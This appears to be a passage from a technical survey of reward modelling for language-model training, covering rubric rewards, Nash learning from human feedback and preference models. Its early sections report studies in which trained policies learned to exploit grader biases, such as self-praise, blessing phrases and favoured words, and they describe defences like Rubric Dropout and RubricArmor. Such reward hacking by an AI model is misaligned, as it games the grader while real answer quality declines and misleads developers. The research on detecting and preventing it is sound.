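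HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to things an answer should avoid. On its prompts, the judges without a rubric still preferred the starting model, but only 57% of the time, and the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. This fits the explanation, although the prompts also differed. A better grader also helped. In GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

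Pyatkin and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a model with program checks alone. The model learned to satisfy the constraints and neglect the question.

### Planting a bias in the grader

Real graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked independently of Scale AI and planted a single known bias in each run:

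reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × bias

"Bias" is 1 if the answer has a particular feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. The ordinary score still measured quality, so the researchers could see when it diverged from the bias score. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical prompts, which gave eight combinations of feature and prompt type.

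The policy exploited the bias in six of them. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, depending largely on whether the feature tended to appear in good answers. Using data from the first 60 steps, Wang, Hao and colleagues divided the odds of finding the feature in successful answers by the odds in unsuccessful ones. On the instruction-following prompts, this ratio was 1.09 for the favoured words, 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise, and exploitation began at steps 116, 301 and 478 respectively. The medical runs followed the same order. If the bank's grader gave higher scores to cheerful openings, and good answers tended to have them, the policy would probably start exploiting this bias early.

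Exploitation usually grew fast once it began, except with the fixed format. When asked directly to use that format, Qwen3-4B succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bias toward self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, well below the untrained model's. The other two exploited biases removed most of the improvement, leaving scores of 43.2 and 44.4. Scores on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark with a language model as judge, often hardly changed, perhaps because its judge gives higher scores to some of the same features. The planted bonus was large because the study counted any ordinary score above 0.5 as a success. These results therefore show how exploitation develops but not how common it is.

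### Rubric Dropout

A policy gains most from a shortcut when the same criterion rewards it at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward, and chooses a new part at each step. The rewards for all answers to one prompt use the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The grader already checks each answer against the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra grading.

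Their experiments used GPT-4o mini as the grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, as an independent judge. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific rubrics, then tested them on HealthBench-Hard and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. Without dropout, Sonnet's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. These are Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter models:

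| Criteria hidden | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. Training without dropout and stopping at the peak would have produced a much better model than training to the end with dropout, so dropout is most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop. In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse score late in training than hiding none. The gains also varied with model size, and each setting had only one training run.

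In the medical test, POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the current answers differ, did worse than no intervention, with a late score of 27.0%. It may have increased the reward for the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

Yang, Guo and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why dropout works. If w_k is the weight of criterion k, δ_k is how far an answer's verdict on it lies above the group average, and f is the chance of hiding each criterion, then the answer's lead over the group has

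mean = (1 − f) · Σ w_k δ_k

variance = f(1 − f) · Σ w_k² δ_k²

Suppose one answer leads by 3 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of three. With f = 0.5, both leads average 1.5, but the variance is 2.25 for the first answer and 0.75 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the reward less reliable for an answer that depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Shortcuts often rely on one such criterion, but a strict rule is also a single heavily weighted criterion. With half the criteria hidden, an answer without an APR would go unpunished in about half the steps, so the bank should exempt its strict rules from dropout.

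Hiding criteria at random also works less well when some of them overlap. If two criteria reward the same thing, hiding each one 50% of the time hides both only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout hides similar criteria together, and it improved Sonnet's scores further in both fields and at every model size.

### RubricArmor

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to repair the rubric before training begins. Their system, RubricArmor, repeats these steps for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row bring no change:

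1. A language model writes an answer that should earn full marks despite a serious defect.
2. The grader checks that it does earn full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real.
3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The grader confirms that the answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria are intact.

In one example, an answer to a question about the capital of France names Paris but places it in Asia. It passes the original rubric, which checks only the name, but not the repaired one. Each criterion must also cover only one requirement, which should reduce the errors graders make with combined criteria.

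On nine sets of preference pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.09% of the time on average, compared with 70.11% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 73.97% for the strongest alternative, from *Chasing the Tail* (2025). Accuracy was lower when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out flawed answers (71.69%), and when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad (72.80%). The repairs hardly lengthened the rubrics, so the improvement came from better criteria.

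Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three policies with rubrics for 2,000 prompts, and RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with RubricArmor won 33.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons after adjustment for length, compared with 32.4% for the best alternative and 28.9% before training. As they say, this is indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking, because they don't report whether quality fell as training continued.

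The bank could run such attacks once on its fixed rules and reuse the result for every loan question. But the bank would have to give the judge those rules, because a general model may not rate a missing APR as a serious defect.

### The same decline in ordinary reward models

Learned reward models already had this problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), true quality rose, peaked and then declined as the policy kept optimising the learned reward. *Chasing the Tail* later traced over-optimisation to errors among the highest-scoring answers, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research. A reward model that can't tell an excellent answer from a good one gives the policy little useful guidance once most of its answers are good. The survey also applies this result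 to rubrics, because two answers that meet every criterion get the same score, however much they differ in quality.

It is unclear whether policies exploit rubrics or ordinary reward models more easily. None of these studies trained the same policy on the same prompts against a strong example of each and then tested both results with independent judges. A better scorer seems to help in either case, since Zhang and colleagues saw clear signs of reward hacking only with the smaller of their Bradley-Terry models.

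Rubrics make grading errors easier to trace because a developer can see which criteria the grader wrongly accepted. Rubric Dropout and RubricArmor both depend on separate criteria that can be hidden or revised. Remedies for ordinary reward models, such as combining several of them, require training more models.

### A theorem about fixed criteria

Chen, Han and colleagues also make a theoretical case for rubrics, arguing that scalar rewards fail in practice because they must fail in theory. They cite a theorem from Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, a method in which a language model writes new criteria for each prompt before grading. The theorem says that for any finite set of criteria c_1 to c_n, some true reward R exists for which

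minimum over all α and β of E[(R − Σ α_i c_i − β)²] = Var(R)

In other words, no weighted sum of the criteria predicts R any better than always guessing its average. A reward uncorrelated with every criterion must exist because weighted sums of n criteria and a constant form a space of at most n + 1 dimensions, while the possible rewards over a large collection of prompts and answers form a space with many more.

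The bank's APR rule is an example. Suppose one criterion is "the answer states an APR", the other is "the question is about a loan", and all four combinations are equally common. An answer is good if both are true or both are false. Half the answers with an APR are good, and so are half of those without one. The same holds for loan questions and other questions, so no weighted sum of the two criteria helps. But a rubric that asks for an APR only when the question is about a loan gets every case right using the same two facts, because the theorem rules out only weighted sums.

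The theorem limits any fixed set of criteria, including a fixed rubric, and the survey uses it to argue against fixed rubrics in a later chapter. It doesn't show that scalar scores are inadequate, since the true reward R is itself a single number for each answer and a scalar score equal to R would be perfect.

Writing new criteria for each prompt doesn't entirely avoid the problem. If the rubric writer and grader always give the same total for the same prompt and answer, that total counts as one fixed criterion, and some reward is uncorrelated with it too. Gupta and colleagues conjecture only informally that the theorem might not apply to a system that can keep adding criteria.

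They also say that the theorem is not meant to show that fixed criteria perform badly in practice. It proves that any given set of criteria fails to capture some reward, but not that people care about that reward or are likely to encounter it. The survey goes further and claims that the probability of a fixed rubric matching the true reward approaches zero as tasks become more diverse. That doesn't follow from the theorem, which assigns no probabilities to rewards.

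## Nash learning and general preference models: comparing answers without a score

Even when the reward comes from a rubric or a program, training usually gives each answer its own score. Another group of methods evaluates answers only in pairs. A model reads two answers to the same question and estimates how likely people are to prefer one over the other. These estimates don't have to fit any overall ranking.

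### Consistent people, inconsistent majorities

Suppose three answers to the bank's car-loan question rank as follows on three qualities:

| Answer | Disclosure of the APR | Detail | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, states the APR prominently | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B: long, puts the APR in a footnote | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C: very clear, omits the APR | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

A third of the labellers judge by disclosure, a third by detail and a third by clarity. Answer A beats B by two to one (on disclosure and clarity), B beats C by two to one (on disclosure and detail), and C beats A by two to one (on detail and clarity). Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use an example with the same structure to show that a group can have cyclic preferences even if every member ranks the answers consistently.

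To match the first two results, a Bradley-Terry model must score A 0.69 (ln 2) above B and B 0.69 above C. A then leads C by 1.39, so the model predicts that A will beat C 80% of the time, but C actually wins 67% of the time. As with the earlier cycle, no set of scores fits all three results.

### A game between two policies

Munos and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, train a preference model that takes the prompt and both answers as input and estimates P(y beats y′), the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. They then look for the policy

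π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π beats π′)]

Nash learning looks for the policy π* whose worst win rate against any opponent is as high as possible. In the corresponding game, two policies each write an answer and try to win the comparison. When both use π*, neither can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. No policy can do better than 50% against a copy of itself, and π* wins at least 50% against every opponent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls such a policy a von Neumann winner.

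Suppose a policy gives the bank's three answers with probabilities a, b and c. Its win rates are

against A: 1/2 + (c − b)/6

against B: 1/2 + (a − c)/6

against C: 1/2 + (b − a)/6

These are all at least 1/2 only if c is at least b, a is at least c, and b is at least a, which means a = b = c = 1/3. A policy that always gave A, for example, would lose to C two-thirds of the time.

The equilibrium therefore omits the APR in a third of its answers. Munos and colleagues think such a mixture better reflects people's diverse preferences. They also point out that it changes smoothly when the groups of labellers change slightly in size, while a policy that maximises a learned score can switch abruptly from always giving one answer to always giving another. Their argument is reasonable when customers disagree about how much detail they want, but the APR disclosure is required whatever customers prefer.

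### More votes for the rule can mean more violations

Now suppose 40% of labellers judge by disclosure, 30% by detail and 30% by clarity. A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The equilibrium is then 40% A, 20% B and 40% C. More labellers care about the APR than before, yet the policy omits it more often, because C's lead over A has shrunk and a smaller share of B is enough to offset C.

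A Bradley-Terry fit to the same choices would rank A first and C last, because A has an average win rate of 55% against the other two answers and C has one of 45%. The Bradley-Terry score would therefore serve the bank better here. If more than half of the labellers judge by disclosure, A beats both rivals and the equilibrium always gives A. If most labellers overlook the omission and C beats every compliant answer, the equilibrium always gives C.

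Nash learning fixes the fault shown in the Borda count example. Its equilibrium would always give the answer with the APR, which beat both rivals but didn't get the highest Bradley-Terry score. Munos and colleagues add that an ideal preference model, unlike fitted scores, doesn't depend on which answers appear most often in the training data, although a model trained on limited data still might.

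The bank could enforce its rule by overriding the preference model whenever only one of two answers states the APR, setting that answer's chance of winning to 1. A policy that sometimes broke the rule would then lose to the best mixture of compliant answers, so no equilibrium could include a violation. In the example, the policy would drop C and always give A. The override is a gate applied to pairs and, like any gate, needs a reliable compliance check.

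### Training against a mixed opponent

To approximate the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues developed an algorithm called Nash-MD. (MD stands for mirror descent, an optimisation method.) The version for language models repeats these steps:

1. The current policy writes an answer y to a prompt.
2. An opponent writes another answer, y′.
3. The preference model estimates P(y beats y′).
4. The policy receives that probability minus 1/2, less a KL penalty, and becomes more likely to write y if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

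The opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the starting model:

π′(y|x) ∝ π(y|x)^(1−m) · π_ref(y|x)^m

With m = 0 the policy plays against itself, and with m = 1 it plays against the starting model. Pure self-play can cycle from A to C to B and back to A. Mixing in the starting model damps this cycling. Munos and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty in a simplified setting, with exact updates and a separate probability for every answer. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this equilibrium as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often but not always.

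The penalty therefore leaves some violations here too. Suppose a compliant answer beats a violation 95% of the time and the starting model is equally likely to give either. With a penalty weight of τ, the odds of complying at equilibrium are e^(0.45/τ), because complying raises an answer's expected win rate by 0.45. At τ = 0.1, about 1.1% of answers would still break the rule. The experiments used τ = 0.008, which in theory would leave almost no violations.

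Those experiments used summaries of Reddit posts. After training on 92,820 comparisons, a preference model with 3 billion parameters agreed with people about 78% of the time on test data, compared with 76% for a Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size. Munos and colleagues then trained policies with each model and had PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model, judge the summaries those policies wrote.

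| Opponent during training | Win rate against the policy trained on the reward model |
|---|---|
| The policy itself (m = 0) | 48.9% |
| Mixture, m = 0.125 | 59.8% |
| Mixture, m = 0.25 | 51.9% |
| Mixture, m = 0.375 | 56.1% |
| Mixture, m = 0.5 | 50.1% |
| Mixture, m = 0.75 | 28.4% |
| The starting model (m = 1) | 14.8% |

A little mixing seems to help, though 59.8% is the best result from several settings. The policy trained only against the starting model beat that model 94% of the time but lost to every other trained policy, possibly because it overfitted to one opponent. Munos and colleagues say they did not intend to show that Nash learning is better, because the two methods depend on different learned models and a fair comparison would need larger experiments.

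### A vector for each answer

Comparing 16 answers directly takes 120 comparisons, and a model that reads two answers together may change its verdict when they swap places. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with the General Preference Model (GPM). It reads each answer once and turns it into a vector. In two dimensions, it compares vectors v and w by calculating

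s = λ(v₁w₂ − v₂w₁)

and the first answer wins with probability σ(s). Swapping the answers only changes the sign of s, a property called antisymmetry, so the two win probabilities always add up to 1.

Three vectors spaced evenly around a circle reproduce the bank's cycle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

With λ = 0.8, the comparison of A with B gives 0.8 × (1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5)), or about 0.69. B against C and C against A give the same result. Since σ(0.69) is 67%, the model reproduces the labellers' two-to-one majority in each comparison. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which λ = 1 and each answer's vector is (r, 1), where r is its score. The formula then reduces to the difference between the two scores.

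The full model adds up the results from several pairs of coordinates, with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough coordinates this form can represent any set of pairwise preferences. But because the results are summed, a large enough lead on other coordinate pairs could outweigh compliance.

GPM was right 100% of the time on each of four test sets built from preference cycles, such as instruction following over honesty, honesty over helpfulness, and helpfulness over instruction following. Bradley-Terry models were right between 50.0% and 62.9% of the time. No set of scores can match more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so a Bradley-Terry model can't do better than about 67%. The test sets are cyclic by design, so they don't show how common cycles are in practice. Cycles were rare in the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analysed.

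On the ordinary comparisons in RewardBench, the best 2-billion-parameter GPM averaged 82.3, compared with 74.9 for a Bradley-Terry model. With 8 billion parameters, the gap was much smaller, at 91.9 against 90.6. At both sizes, GPM scored 0.4 points lower on safety, the category closest to strict rules, so its greater flexibility did not help there.

The gains in policy training were also doubtful. After three rounds with the 8-billion-parameter models, the GPM-trained policy won 41.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons and the Bradley-Terry policy won 38.6%. But the GPM policy's answers averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for the Bradley-Terry policy. When win rates were adjusted for length, the Bradley-Terry policy was ahead by 40.4% to 39.0%.

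### Keeping the dimensions separate

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the sum is taken too early. For each pair of coordinates, its method measures how well an answer does against the others in its group. It normalises the results for each pair separately, then adds them using GPM's weights, much as GDPO does with separate rewards.

The method also monitors how much of the variation between answers comes from each pair of coordinates. If one pair's share grows well beyond its initial level, which may indicate reward hacking, the method lowers that pair's weight and raises the KL penalty.

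The policy trained with an 8-billion-parameter general preference model won 56.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons after adjustment for length, while the one trained using GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model won 41.9%. The first policy's answers were shorter, averaging 1,600 tokens against 1,893. Its win rate was 44.2% when the preference model used only one pair of coordinates, so most of the gain came from using several. The monitor added 3.7 points after three passes through the data and 8.7 after five. GPT-4 Turbo judged all of these comparisons, and every policy started from the same model.

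Umer and colleagues prove that their method rejects an answer that exploits one dimension if the answer's weighted losses on the other dimensions exceed its gain on that one. The same is true of any weighted sum, so the proof doesn't show that the method will protect a rule. They also acknowledge that the method can't recover a quality that GPM fails to represent. If labellers rarely noticed a missing APR, there might be no dimension for the method to protect.

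*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes separating the part of people's preferences that fits a ranking from the part that forms cycles.

### Reasoning before the score

Some researchers keep the Bradley-Terry model but let a language model think before it scores an answer. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, have a model write an assessment of one answer and then ask it whether the answer is good. The probability of "Yes" takes the place of the worth in Bradley and Terry's original formula:

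P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Here p is the average probability of "Yes" over all the assessments the model might write. People's choices don't reveal which assessment is right, so training must estimate this average from a sample. The method, BTPO, samples four assessments of each answer. For the preferred answer, it more strongly reinforces assessments that lead to a higher probability of "Yes", and for the rejected answer it makes such assessments less likely. As in ordinary Bradley-Terry training, pairs the model currently gets wrong influence training the most.

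These are the accuracies of judges built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Training | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry score, no reasoning | 67.4% | 63.4% | 80.4% |
| GRPO, compares two answers | 65.3% | 53.4% | 50.2% |
| GRPO, scores each answer alone | 58.7% | 50.0% | 58.4% |
| BTPO | 72.2% | 65.2% | 84.2% |

The GRPO judges received a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0 otherwise. Feng and colleagues gave them no example judgements to imitate first, and some of their failures were formatting errors, so the table may understate what such judges can do. In a test with a smaller model, removing the extra influence of misjudged pairs cut BTPO's mathematics accuracy from 81.6% to 62.1%. This suggests the Bradley-Terry likelihood itself contributes a lot.

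The formula depends only on the ratio between the two "Yes" probabilities, so 0.8 and 0.2 fit the choices exactly as well as 0.4 and 0.1. The bank therefore still couldn't treat 0.5 as a pass mark for compliance.

### Learning from written critiques

Wang, Wang and colleagues compared models' critiques with human ones and found that a judge can also choose correctly for a bad reason. They therefore train the judge on the human critiques as well as the choices. The judge gets −1 for an invalid format, 0 for the wrong choice and 1 for the right choice, plus a bonus if its critique makes enough of the same main points as the human critique. Another language model measures the overlap.

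Few datasets include written critiques, so they also trained a model to predict the reward for data without them. They kept updating this model as the judge's critiques changed, because a fixed version became less accurate during training. Giving the bonus on only some of the data worked worse than giving no bonus.

Across seven benchmarks, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its individual scores.) An 8-billion-parameter single-score model from Skywork averaged 68.7%. With 32 billion parameters, the critique-trained judge averaged 73.0%, compared with 71.8% for a 70-billion-parameter single-score model.

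Wang, Wang and colleagues then used the 7-billion-parameter judge to train a policy. GRPO needs a reward for each answer, so they compared the answers in a double-elimination tournament and converted the results into scores. On average across four language model judges, the resulting policy won 52.3% of comparisons against a policy trained with a choice-only judge and lost 39.4%.

For the bank, a critique such as "B is clearer but omits the APR" would explain the preference, which an ordinary label doesn't do. This would help only if the person writing the critique noticed the omission.
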